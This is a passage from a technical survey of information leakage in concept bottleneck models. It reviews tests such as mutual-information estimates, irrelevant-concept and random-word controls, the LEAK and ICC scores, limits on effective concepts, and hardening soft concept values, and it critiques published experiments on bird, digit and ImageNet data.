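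Estimates without guarantees can still be accurate. In an artificial test with a true value of 106.3 nats, McAllester and Stratos obtained 104.2 from a difference of two log-losses, while six estimators based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62. The same method gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for pairs of translated sentences. When the pairs were randomly shuffled, so that the true value was about zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. A tester can measure the errors in predicting one label in the same way, by shuffling complete rows of layer values among inputs with identical true concepts. These errors should be smaller than those in predicting a whole article.

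Testing for exactly zero leakage means testing whether the label is independent of the layer once the true concepts are known. Shah and Peters proved a limit on such conditional independence tests in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). If a test keeps its false-alarm rate below a chosen level, such as 5%, for every continuous distribution without leakage, it detects any given leak no more often than that level.

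Binary concepts can avoid this difficulty because they allow the within-group shuffle described for probes. But *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shows that the difficulty returns when conditioning values rarely repeat. On the bird dataset, species-level concept labels may leave only one species in each group, and labelling each photograph separately would leave many groups with a single photograph.

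*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) examines a weaker requirement, that the false-alarm rate only approach the chosen level as data increase, at a speed that may depend on the distribution. Even then, every test has some dependent distributions that it detects barely more often than its false-alarm rate, however much data it receives. But Sutherland constructs a test that eventually detects any dependence above a threshold chosen in advance. With enough data, a tester can therefore look for leakage above a stated size, but can't use this result to determine in advance how much data is enough.

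### Penalising mutual information during training

Some researchers try to prevent leakage by adding a mutual-information penalty to the training loss. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, by Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, uses the penalty β I(x; ĉ), where β sets its strength. In one of the paper's two versions, the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each concept's logit, then adds random noise so that the logits for each input follow a known normal distribution, p(ĉ | x). The estimator averages log p(ĉ | x) − log p(ĉ), using 64 randomly chosen samples to approximate p(ĉ). It avoids the limit proved by McAllester and Stratos only because it assumes a particular distribution, and it comes with no guarantee.

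Galliamov and colleagues report the OIS, the NIS and the effect of correcting concept values as evidence that leakage fell. For a jointly trained CBM with soft concepts on the bird photographs, the penalty reduced the OIS from 4.7% to 2.0% and the NIS from 66.3% to 62.3%, and raised task accuracy from 70.8% to 72.6%. For an independently trained CBM with hard concepts, the OIS fell only from 3.8% to 3.7%, well within the variation between runs.

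The penalised models add noise to the logits, which the plain CBMs do not, and the noise alone may blur some fine codes. Six values of β between 0.1 and 0.9 gave nearly the same accuracy, so it is unclear how much the penalty itself contributed. The published scores also seem to contain a copying error. For two of the unpenalised models, all the OIS and NIS values for a dataset of animals, including the standard deviations, match those for the birds to the last digit, although the datasets have different images and concepts.

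The penalty did not always lower the estimated I(x; ĉ), the quantity it penalises, either. For the joint CBM, the estimate was higher with the penalty than without it. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the plain CBM had discarded useful information and that the penalised model kept more of what the task needs. That may be right, but I(x; ĉ) and the impurity scores still moved in opposite directions. For IntCEM, a variant of the CEM, both fell.

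I(x; ĉ) is a poor measure of leakage because it includes the information that the concepts are supposed to carry. In the running example, it is 2 bits for the leaking unit and 1 bit for a clean unit, but also 1 bit for a unit that outputs the hidden bit instead of its concept. A lower value could therefore mean less leakage or worse concepts.

Even a better-chosen quantity becomes weak evidence once training minimises its estimate, because training can lower the estimate either by removing information or by moving it into a form that the estimator doesn't detect. The second happened in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, where a new classifier recovered the attribute that the adversary could not. Almudévar and colleagues provide stronger evidence for their minimal CBM, because they afterwards trained new networks to predict withheld attributes that the penalty did not cover.

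Training a model against the conditional measure, which Makonnen and colleagues suggest as future work, would create the same problem. The encoder could learn a code that the second classifier is too weak to use. A tester would then need to train a new second classifier, preferably of a different type from the one used in training, on the finished layer.

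## Testing whether irrelevant concepts still predict the task

With the conditional measure, a weak first classifier can make a clean layer look leaky. This risk disappears if the true concepts carry no information about the label, because the first entropy is then just H(y). The irrelevant-concept test uses this special case:

1. The tester picks a set S of concepts whose true values, taken together, are independent of the task label, so that I(c_S; y) = 0.
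2. The tester discards all other units and trains a new head to predict the label from the remaining values ĉ_S.
3. The tester compares the head's accuracy on held-out data with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Any reliable excess is leakage.

In the running example, a flexible head reaches 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting a concept badly can't hide the leak here, because the concept has no legitimate information about the task to lose.

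The concepts must be irrelevant as a group. In the earlier example where the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is true, neither concept alone predicts the label, but the pair determines it. A tester who checked them one at a time would treat both as irrelevant and then report a leak in a layer that has none.

### Fours and fives that never appear

Mahinpei and colleagues ran this test on handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They used equal numbers of odd and even digits and left every four and five out of the training and test data. Both concepts were false for every image, so the concept labels carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even.

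The encoder was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units that output a probability for each of the two concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained it on the concept labels alone and froze it before training a head of the same architecture to predict odd or even from the two probabilities, so training on the task could not have caused the encoder to leak. The head should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69% on test images. Because odd and even were equally common, that accuracy is possible only if the two probabilities carry at least 0.11 bits about the odd-or-even label.

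Their explanation is that a concept probability reflects how far the input lies from the concept's decision boundary. For a linear classifier this is exact, because the logit, w·x + b, is the signed distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of w. Two images can both be clearly "not a four" and still get different probabilities because they lie at different distances from the boundary. The probabilities therefore preserve part of the layout of the data.

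The layout was useful for the task in this experiment. The first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most, alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "four" unit's output correlated with that component at −0.72, and the "five" unit's at −0.67.

The encoder saw no fours or fives in training, so every label was "no" and training could only push its outputs down. It can't have learned the boundary of a real four. The remaining differences in output between images probably came more from the network's starting weights and the general shape of the data than from either concept. This makes the result more worrying, because it suggests that a unit can leak information without having learned its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage from concepts defined by random hyperplanes. The amount of leakage varied with the architecture and training settings,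 so the 69% figure applies to one set-up.

They therefore warn that tremors and Parkinson's disease may not be strongly correlated in the data even if a model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" is a strong sign of Parkinson's.

### Adding concepts from least to most relevant

Few datasets contain a concept that is never true. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a graded version, called LEAK, that uses the whole concept set:

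1. The tester computes the Pearson correlation between each true concept and the label, and orders the concepts from least to most correlated.
2. For each ℓ from 1 to k, the tester trains two linear support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes with a flat boundary) on the first ℓ concepts. One receives the true labels and the other receives the model's values.
3. The tester scores both with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives found. The difference, gap_ℓ, is the F1 from the model's values minus the F1 from the true labels.
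4. The tester sets negative gaps to zero, averages the gaps and rescales the result:

LEAK = (1 / (kZ)) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0), where Z = 1 − (1/k) Σ_ℓ F1_ℓ(true).

Dividing by Z makes the maximum 1, which a layer reaches if its values predict the label perfectly at every step. Suppose that, as four concepts are added one at a time, the true concepts give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and the model's values give 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. The positive gaps add up to 0.7 and kZ is 1.4, so LEAK is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5.

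The paper applied the score to three datasets. In Shapes3D, the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object using 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. The third dataset was the one used for the bird task. An ordinary CBM learned from human concept labels, while the other models obtained their concepts from vision-language models. LaBo passes CLIP's scores straight to the head, and LF-CBM trains its units to reproduce such scores. VLG-CBM trains on labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text queries. A simple baseline trains on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a model that answers questions about images.

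| Model | Shapes3D: label F1 | Shapes3D: LEAK | CelebA: label F1 | CelebA: LEAK | Birds: label F1 | Birds: LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

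The clearest case is LF-CBM on Shapes3D. CLIP's concept annotations had an average precision of 32% and recall of 30%, yet the model detected the red pill almost perfectly. The ordinary CBM also leaked on this dataset, although its concepts were nearly perfect.

The LLaVA baseline's 0.99 on CelebA may be due to the prompt, which stated the image's class before asking about each attribute. In CelebA, the class is the person's gender, so the answers about beards and lipstick could have reflected the stated gender instead of the photograph.

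On CelebA, every model still had a positive gap when all 39 concepts were included, which the paper takes as evidence of extra, stylistic information in the layer. Errors in the human labels could also account for some of the gap.

The low scores on the birds are weak evidence that a layer is free of unintended information. If the true attributes are labelled by species, even small groups of them identify the bird well, so a model with inaccurate concepts predicts the species less accurately than they do and its gaps are negative. LF-CBM identified the species almost as well as the ordinary CBM, although CLIP's annotations had a precision of only 53%. Its units probably carried much information that their names don't describe, but clipping reduced the score almost to zero.

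### How a leak escapes the score

A leak in a relevant concept barely affects LEAK. Suppose a layer has nine irrelevant concepts and one relevant one. The true values of the irrelevant concepts predict the task with an F1 of 0.5, and adding the relevant concept raises it to 0.95. If the unit for the relevant concept leaks the entire label, the only positive gap is 0.05, at the last step, and LEAK is 0.01. If the first irrelevant unit leaks the label instead, every gap is as large as it can be and LEAK is 1. The strict version of the test misses a leak in a relevant unit because the tester discards that unit.

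LEAK also depends on the order of the irrelevant concepts, falling from 1 to 0.12 if the leaking unit comes ninth instead of first. All nine concepts are equally irrelevant, so random error in the estimated correlations determines their order. Such ties also occur in Shapes3D, where ten floor colours and ten wall colours are all irrelevant to the object. A tester can shuffle the tied concepts several times and average the results, or look at the gap for each unit separately.

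Pearson correlation can also misjudge relevance. If a binary concept and a binary label have zero correlation, they are independent, but this isn't true of combinations of concepts or of labels with more than two classes. If three equally common classes are numbered 1, 2 and 3, a concept that is true only of class 2 has zero correlation with the class number, although it identifies that class perfectly. With 200 bird species, the correlation would depend on the order in which the species were numbered. The paper also describes ordering concepts by increasing correlation and does not mention ignoring the sign. "Wearing lipstick" is negatively correlated with being male, so a signed ranking would place it among the least relevant concepts.

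The result also depends on the choice of head. In the running example, a linear support vector machine fails just as logistic regression did, so LEAK is zero. The paper acknowledges that a linear classifier may miss information that one concept's unit encodes non-linearly about another. Mahinpei and colleagues used a head with two hidden layers, and a linear head might have scored below 69% on the same two values.

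### How much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision

LEAK fits new classifiers, so it measures what the layer contains. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) instead propose the Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC), which measures how far the existing model's decisions rest on irrelevant concepts. They used it to compare bottleneck architectures, training strategies and decision processes on common image datasets. Their main result is that a model can match state-of-the-art accuracy using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. They call ICC the first metric to quantify leakage in CBMs directly, although LEAK and the conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues had appeared about six months earlier.

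A simple share, which is not ICC itself, illustrates the general idea. In a linear head with weights W, unit i adds W_ji ĉ_i to the score of class j. The share of irrelevant concepts in that score is

Σ_{i irrelevant} |W_ji ĉ_i| / Σ_i |W_ji ĉ_i|.

If relevant units contribute 2.0 in total and irrelevant units contribute 0.5, the irrelevant units' share is 20%. This share depends on each unit's zero point. Adding 1 to all of a unit's values and adjusting the head's constant term to compensate changes the contributions but not the predictions, so a tester should standardise the units first.

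Any measure of this type counts unintended information in a relevant unit as part of that unit's relevant contribution. If the "wing colour" unit also encodes the background, the measure attributes the head's use of the background to "wing colour". The result of Schoen and colleagues therefore shows that high accuracy does not require irrelevant concepts, but not that the relevant units encode only their own concepts.

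Concepts that each contribute little can also change many predictions together. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) kept only the five largest weights for each species in several bird-classification models. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's. A list of the top five concepts would therefore have explained these models' decisions poorly.

### Random words in place of concepts

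The bird dataset has no irrelevant concepts to test. Its attribute labels depend only on the species, so any attribute that varies between species carries information about the species. Testing is also difficult when a language model wrote the concept list, because these models usually have no true concept labels. In both cases, a tester can replace the whole concept set with random words or untrained units and rebuild the model. If accuracy hardly changes, it did not depend on the meaning of the concepts.

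Srivastava and colleagues cite an early result of this kind. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues found that a randomly selected set of concepts approached the accuracy of a carefully chosen one as the number of concepts grew. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Roth, Kim and colleagues found that random words and characters worked about as well as real descriptions when CLIP classified images without a trained head. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this second setting is very different and does not address leakage.

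They also prove why a large random layer works. Let z be the d features that an image network passes to a concept layer, and let the layer compute k values W_c z, where W_c contains random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Any linear classifier on the features has the form wᵀz + b. A linear head on the k random values can approximate its score with an expected squared error of at most

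λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The head can form any combination of the k random directions, so it can reproduce the part of w that lies in their span. On average, a fraction 1 − k/d of w's squared length lies outside. Once k reaches d, the directions span the whole space and nothing is lost.

The last step holds for any d directions that span the feature space, random or not, because they preserve all its linear information whether or not their names are meaningful. In the published bird models, LF-CBM used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM 723 and LaBo at least 2,000, while ResNet-18, a common image network, produces 512 features. Label accuracy therefore can't show whether a large linear concept layer has learned its concepts.

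### Limiting each class to five concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose to restrict this effect by limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the head:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1{W_ij ≠ 0},

where C is the number of classes. They compared models with an untrained random layer at an NEC of 5. The table gives task accuracy.

| Images and image network | Random layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
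|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a random layer came close to the best accuracy when each class could use many units, but its accuracy dropped quickly as fewer were allowed. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a small NEC controls leakage. The last row of the table is a serious exception. With an image network already trained to identify birds, five random units per species gave 68.9% accuracy, 15 points above LF-CBM and only 7 below VLG-CBM. That network's features probably separate the species so well that even a few random mixtures of the features are informative.

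A small NEC limits how many units the head can combine, but not how much information each unit carries. In the running example, a single unit leaks the whole label. The random control doesn't measure how much the trained units carry either, because it tests a different layer from the one in the finished model. VLG-CBM's 35-point lead over random units on the bird images with CLIP suggests that its training on concept labels helped, but its trained units could still carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

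### Roman law and random strings

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested two deliberately irrelevant concept sets on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals. One set contained words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes", and the other contained 2,500 random strings of letters. Models with a linear encoder and a linear head still reached more than 85% accuracy with either set, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier that used the image features directly.

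If the layer computes W_c z from the features z and the head multiplies the result by W_f, the two steps equal a single matrix W_f W_c applied to the features, so the concepts need not constrain the prediction. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. As the theorem implies, the problem arises in full only when the layer has enough units, since a layer with five units can pass on only five combinations of features.

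Tapli and colleagues then put a non-linear function (a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) between two linear layers in the encoder. With relevant concepts, this model reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet100. With random words, its accuracy fell by roughly 25 points and varied more between runs. Accuracy now depended on the concept set, which they take as a sign that predictions pass through the concepts. However, the model still reached about 60% accuracy with random words, when guessing would give 1%.

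The non-linear function may also be only part of the reason for the drop. The encoder learns to reproduce a vision-language model's score for each word, and that score is a linear function of the model's image representation, whatever the word means. Enough perfectly learned scores, even for random words, could therefore preserve that representation. Accuracy may have fallen because the encoder learned those scores less well, rather than because it stopped passing on unrelated information. Tapli and colleagues say the models still need testing for leakage.

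Without true labels, a tester also needs another way to judge whether concepts are relevant. Tapli and colleagues propose converting each image's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computing their entropy. They assume that relevant concepts produce a few high scores, while irrelevant ones produce an even spread. The maximum entropy is 4.61, using natural logarithms. On ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The measure separates the sets much less clearly on the birds, where the entropy was 4.31 for human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law.

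### Concept labels that already contain the class

Irrelevant concepts also get into these models by accident. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* lists "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse" among VLG-CBM's concepts for birds. VLG-CBM discards any concept for which the detector never draws a box, so the detector must have drawn a box for "a loud caw" in at least one photograph.

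VLG-CBM's labelling method could let such concepts predict the class. A language model first lists concepts for each class, and the detector then searches each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. If "a loud caw" is listed for crows but not for gulls, no gull can receive that label, so the label reveals something about the species even if the detector's boxes are meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that this class-dependent labelling still causes leakage in VLG-CBM. The paper also uses a generalisation of NEC to limit how many concepts contribute to a decision, but this limit doesn't correct the labels.

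This also causes false negatives in tests that compare a layer with its true concept labels. A unit that exactly reproduces the detector's labels contains no information beyond them, so a tester who treats those labels as the truth will miss the leak. Detecting it requires new labels from someone who looks at each photograph without knowing its class.

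## Replacing soft concept values with hard ones

A direct way to find out whether a model relies on small differences in confidence is to remove them. The hardening test rounds every concept value to 0 or 1 and treats the lost accuracy as a sign of information in the fractional part:

1. The tester runs the frozen encoder on labelled examples and measures the existing head's accuracy on its outputs ĉ.
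2. The tester replaces each value with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and with 0 otherwise. The usual threshold is 0.5 for probabilities and 0 for logits.
3. The tester runs the frozen head on the rounded values and records the drop in accuracy.
4. The tester trains two new heads of the same type, one on the original values and one on the rounded values, and compares their accuracy on held-out examples.

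In the running example, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in both comparisons, because the rounded values match the true concept exactly.

### Drops that have other causes

A frozen head can fail because it was not trained on the values 0 and 1. Suppose the label is 1 if at least two of three independent concepts are true, and each unit outputs a logit of 3 for "true" and −3 for "false". These units leak nothing, since each takes only two values. The head adds the three logits and predicts 1 if the sum is positive, so its predictions are always right. After rounding, "false" becomes 0 instead of −3, so a single true concept makes the sum positive. The head is now wrong whenever exactly one concept is true, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

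A retrained head would return to 100% by learning a new threshold. The tester can also keep the frozen head and replace each value with a typical output for "true" or "false", in this case 3 or −3. This removes the same information as rounding to 0 and 1, but keeps the values on the scale the head was trained on.

The rounding threshold can cause a false alarm that retraining does not fix. If a unit for a rare attribute outputs 0.4 when the attribute is present and 0.05 when it is absent, rounding at 0.5 turns both into 0. Accuracy then falls because rounding has removed the information about the concept itself. Choosing a separate threshold for each unit, based on its concept accuracy on validation data, avoids this.

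Legitimate uncertainty is harder to separate from leakage. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested hardening on artificial points in a plane, drawn from four clusters, one for each combination of concept value and label. The true concept carried no information about the label. For each version of the concept values, they trained a new classifier that gave each point the most common label among its three nearest neighbours, so a failure to converge could not affect the result.

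| Task | Soft values | Hard values | Average of hard values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear clusters | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Slightly overlapping clusters | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Fully overlapping clusters | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |
| Odd or even digit, concept digits missing | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Odd or even digit, concept digits included | 64.2% | 59.6% | 59.8% |

When the clusters were clearly separated, the concept was easy to predict, and the soft values leaked the label through each point's distance from the concept boundary. In the fully overlapping case, the two clusters for one label coincided, so nobody could determine the concept for those points. An encoder whose soft values correctly reflected this uncertainty also revealed the label. Hardening reduced accuracy to about 50% in both cases, so the test cannot distinguish the leak in the first case from the correct uncertainty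 in the second.

Both cases count as leakage under the definition used here, because the soft value carries information about the label that the true concept lacks. Lockhart and colleagues regard the second case as useful information about the model's uncertainty and try to preserve it. They make several predictions, each with random parts of the encoder switched off, then round each prediction and average the results. The average is close to 0 or 1 when the predictions agree and near 0.5 when they don't. As the last column shows, this restored accuracy on the fully overlapping clusters without restoring the leak on the clear ones. However, the average can still be a fraction. If a hidden attribute such as shade makes a concept harder to see, the predictions will disagree more often, and the average can reveal the shade.

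The digit results are a useful check on the method. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, although they describe the missing digits as threes and fours. With the two concept digits missing, hardening removed the whole advantage over guessing. With them included, hard values gave 59.6% accuracy, close to the 60% possible with the true concepts. Those concepts show whether the digit is odd or even in about a fifth of the images, and a guess is right for half of the rest.

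### Meaningless concepts that predict the task

Those experiments used only one or two concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested more, using concepts that had no human meaning. They took 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 for training and the same number for testing, and the task was again to say whether the digit was odd or even. To define a concept, they gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, added up the weighted pixel values, and labelled an image "true" if its sum was below a random cutoff. Each concept therefore divides the space of images along a random hyperplane. They trained an encoder to predict the concepts, then compared a head that predicted the task from the encoder's soft values with one that received hard values. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

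| Number of random concepts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard values | 55.76% | 65.31% | 72.19% | 73.29% | 78.18% | 78.27% |
| Soft values | 59.16% | 71.57% | 80.62% | 82.69% | 89.68% | 92.39% |
| Difference in points | 3.40 | 6.26 | 8.43 | 9.39 | 11.50 | 14.12 |

A network trained directly on the pixels reached 99%. The hardening test measures only the last row. By that measure, the fractional part would account for 14 points with 100 concepts, but hard values alone were 28 points better than guessing.

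Hard accuracy probably stopped rising at about 78% because of how Mahinpei and colleagues generated the concepts. All the weights were positive, so each sum roughly measured how much ink the image contained. Zeros and sixes usually contain more ink than ones and sevens, so the amount of ink is a fair guide to whether a digit in this set is odd or even. After the first 50 concepts, further cutoffs on nearly the same quantity would add little information.

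Hyperplanes with more varied directions could preserve far more of the data's layout. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero and the cutoff is zero, a random hyperplane separates two inputs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. Two inputs 36° apart therefore differ on 20% of such concepts on average. With 100 concepts, the standard deviation of that share is 4 percentage points, so the zeros and ones give a rough estimate of the angle.

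*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports a finding that hard values cause significantly more leakage than soft ones. Mahinpei and colleagues found the reverse at every number of concepts they tested. For any one encoder, the hard values cannot carry more information than the soft values, because they are computed by rounding the soft values.

It is less clear whether the hard values in this experiment leaked. Mahinpei and colleagues do not specify whether "hard" means the true labels of the random concepts or the encoder's rounded predictions. True labels cannot leak under the definition used here, however well they predict the task. If the hard values were true labels, the experiment shows that a concept set can be informative for reasons unrelated to what its concepts mean.

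### Models built to use hard values

Havasi and colleagues studied models that use hard values from the start. They use independent training, and the head accepts only zeros and ones. For a new input, the model draws 200 sets of binary concept values from the encoder's probabilities, runs the head on each set and averages the results:

p(y | x) = E_{c ∼ p(c|x)} [p(y | c)].

Unlike rounding, this method still lets the final average depend on the exact probability. If the probability of a black wing is 0.8, about 160 of the 200 sets include one. But because the head was trained independently, it has not learned to decode extra information from that fraction.

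They tested these models on the bird photographs and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict a patient's warning score (0 to 15) from vital signs, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The "all concepts" columns give the share of examples where the model got every concept right, which is much stricter than average concept accuracy.

| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: all concepts | Birds: label |
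|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint bird model with λ = 0.01 predicted all 112 concepts correctly only 0.1% of the time, yet its species accuracy was 82.1%. Havasi and colleagues argue that such a result is possible only with leakage. It is strong evidence of leakage, but the 0.1% makes the concept predictions look worse than they are. If errors were independent, an average concept accuracy of 94% would produce that figure, since 0.94¹¹² ≈ 0.001. The model would then get about seven concepts wrong per photograph, and the other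 105 might still be enough to identify many species.

The comparison between the hard and soft models also doesn't isolate the effect of hardening. The hard model predicted all the bird concepts correctly 68.0% of the time, and the independent soft model 48.1%. Hard values cannot explain this gap, because both models train their encoders on the same objective. The hard model also trained for 150 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the soft one, and had a two-layer head instead of a linear one. Either difference could have contributed to its higher label accuracy.

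Havasi and colleagues consider both concept sets complete, so they do not attribute the remaining weakness of the hard models to missing concepts. They attribute it to encoders that predict each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales and the encoder is unsure which. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the sampled sets contain both and another quarter contain neither. Their autoregressive encoder instead predicts the concepts in order, using the concepts it has already chosen:

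p(c | x) = Π_k p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1}).

Once the model has selected fur, it can make scales very unlikely. This raised the share of bird photographs with every concept predicted correctly from 68.0% to 81.4%, and label accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%.

The two bird figures for the autoregressive model are almost equal, which suggests that the encoder often recognises the species and then reproduces that species' list of attributes. Training on species-level labels encourages this. If the encoder's values match those labels exactly, hardening them removes no information.

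### Adding a side channel

When the concept set is incomplete, a hard model loses information that a soft model might leak through its concept values. To recover such information, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a group of unlabelled binary units that the model learns from the task. They used 20 units for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. A small additional network predicts the side channel's values from the concepts alone, so a user can also run the model without extra information from the input.

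Havasi and colleagues trained models on subsets of the concepts. With the side channel, the hard autoregressive model matched the accuracy of a soft joint model. Without the side channel's information, it performed like a hard model that had no side channel. They conclude that the side channel captures exactly the information that the soft model leaks. Equal accuracy doesn't establish this, because two models can reach the same accuracy with different information.

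A tester can also use a side channel to estimate completeness, by comparing how well the head predicts the label when the side channel's values come from the input and when they come only from the true concepts. On the bird data, the estimate reached 1 before accuracy with true concepts stopped rising. Havasi and colleagues explain that some attributes, such as the colour of a hidden belly, help identify the species but are not visible in the photograph.

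Models with extra unlabelled units can be much more accurate. With only 22 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga obtained 47.6% accuracy from an independently trained soft CBM and 73.3% from a model with 500 extra unlabelled units. Replacing the named concepts' soft values with hard ones doesn't show what such units carry, so a tester has to examine them separately. Verghese and colleagues also prove that correcting a concept can make the prediction worse in a model with a side channel.

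### A code made of errors

Parisini and colleagues describe hard models as free of leakage by construction, and Lockhart and colleagues say that thresholding prevents leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may always be a problem, whatever form the concept values take. These claims are compatible. The first is true of a head trained on true concept labels, which could not have learned a code in the encoder's outputs, while the warning is about how much information many binary values can hold.

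Hard concept values can hold much more information than is needed to name a bird's species. Identifying one of the 200 species takes about 7.6 bits, so eight binary units would be enough, but the bird layer has 112 units, which can hold up to 112 bits.

Rounded values can carry surplus information only if some of them are wrong, since otherwise they are identical to the true concepts. The errors can encode that information. Suppose every bird has either a plain wing or a striped wing, never both, and 5% of the photographs have a watermark. The encoder predicts both attributes correctly on ordinary photographs, but switches both on whenever it detects a watermark. One of the two values is then wrong in 5% of images, so their average accuracy falls from 100% to 97.5%. Averaged over all 112 concepts, the drop is less than 0.05 points.

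A head trained on these outputs can recover the watermark perfectly. Hardening does not change the outputs, so the test shows no drop in accuracy and the layer appears clean. True labels never have both attributes switched on, so a head trained on them might respond arbitrarily to that combination, but it could not have learned that the combination indicates a watermark.

The concept error rates limit how much information such codes can carry. Once the true concepts are known, the rounded values r(ĉ) depend only on which units are wrong. The surplus therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the pattern of errors:

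I(y; r(ĉ) | c) ≤ Σ_i h(ε_i), where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and ε_i is the error rate of unit i. The same limit applies if y is replaced with any other attribute. At the 3.1% average error of the joint bird model in Koh and colleagues' experiment, the limit is about 0.2 bits per unit, or 22 bits for the layer. That is almost three times what it takes to name the species. The average error would have to fall below about 0.8% before the limit dropped under 7.6 bits. Most errors in a real model are probably noise or ambiguous photographs, so the actual surplus may be far smaller, but high concept accuracy does not rule it out.

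A tester can look for error codes by counting combinations of rounded values that never occur in the true labels, such as a wing that is both plain and striped. A more general check applies the conditional measure from *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* to the rounded values, replacing the label with the suspected attribute if necessary. In the example, someone can identify the watermark from the true wing pattern and the rounded values together, but not from the true wing pattern alone.

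### Attempts to remove leakage from hard models

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the finding that irrelevant hard concepts can carry information about the class. Their model, SupCBM, has no trained head. A language model lists concepts for each class, and a fixed table of zeros and ones records which concepts belong to which class. The score for class j is

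l_j = Σ_i ĉ_i I_ij,

where I_ij is 1 if concept i belongs to class j. Two classes with identical concept lists always get equal scores, so the model cannot use a hidden difference in confidence to separate them. Each training image receives labels only for concepts listed for its own class, which is meant to keep out irrelevant ones.

This prevents one kind of leakage but not others. The values ĉ_i in the formula are probabilities, so SupCBM is not a hard model in the sense used here. The argument that it eliminates leakage also assumes that the value for a concept unique to one class reflects only whether that concept is present. During training, however, the class label also affects the encoder. A unit for a concept found only in goldfish, such as "fan tail", could learn to recognise goldfish from any visible clue. Training on the concept labels would even encourage this, because they depend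 on the class, as they do in VLG-CBM.

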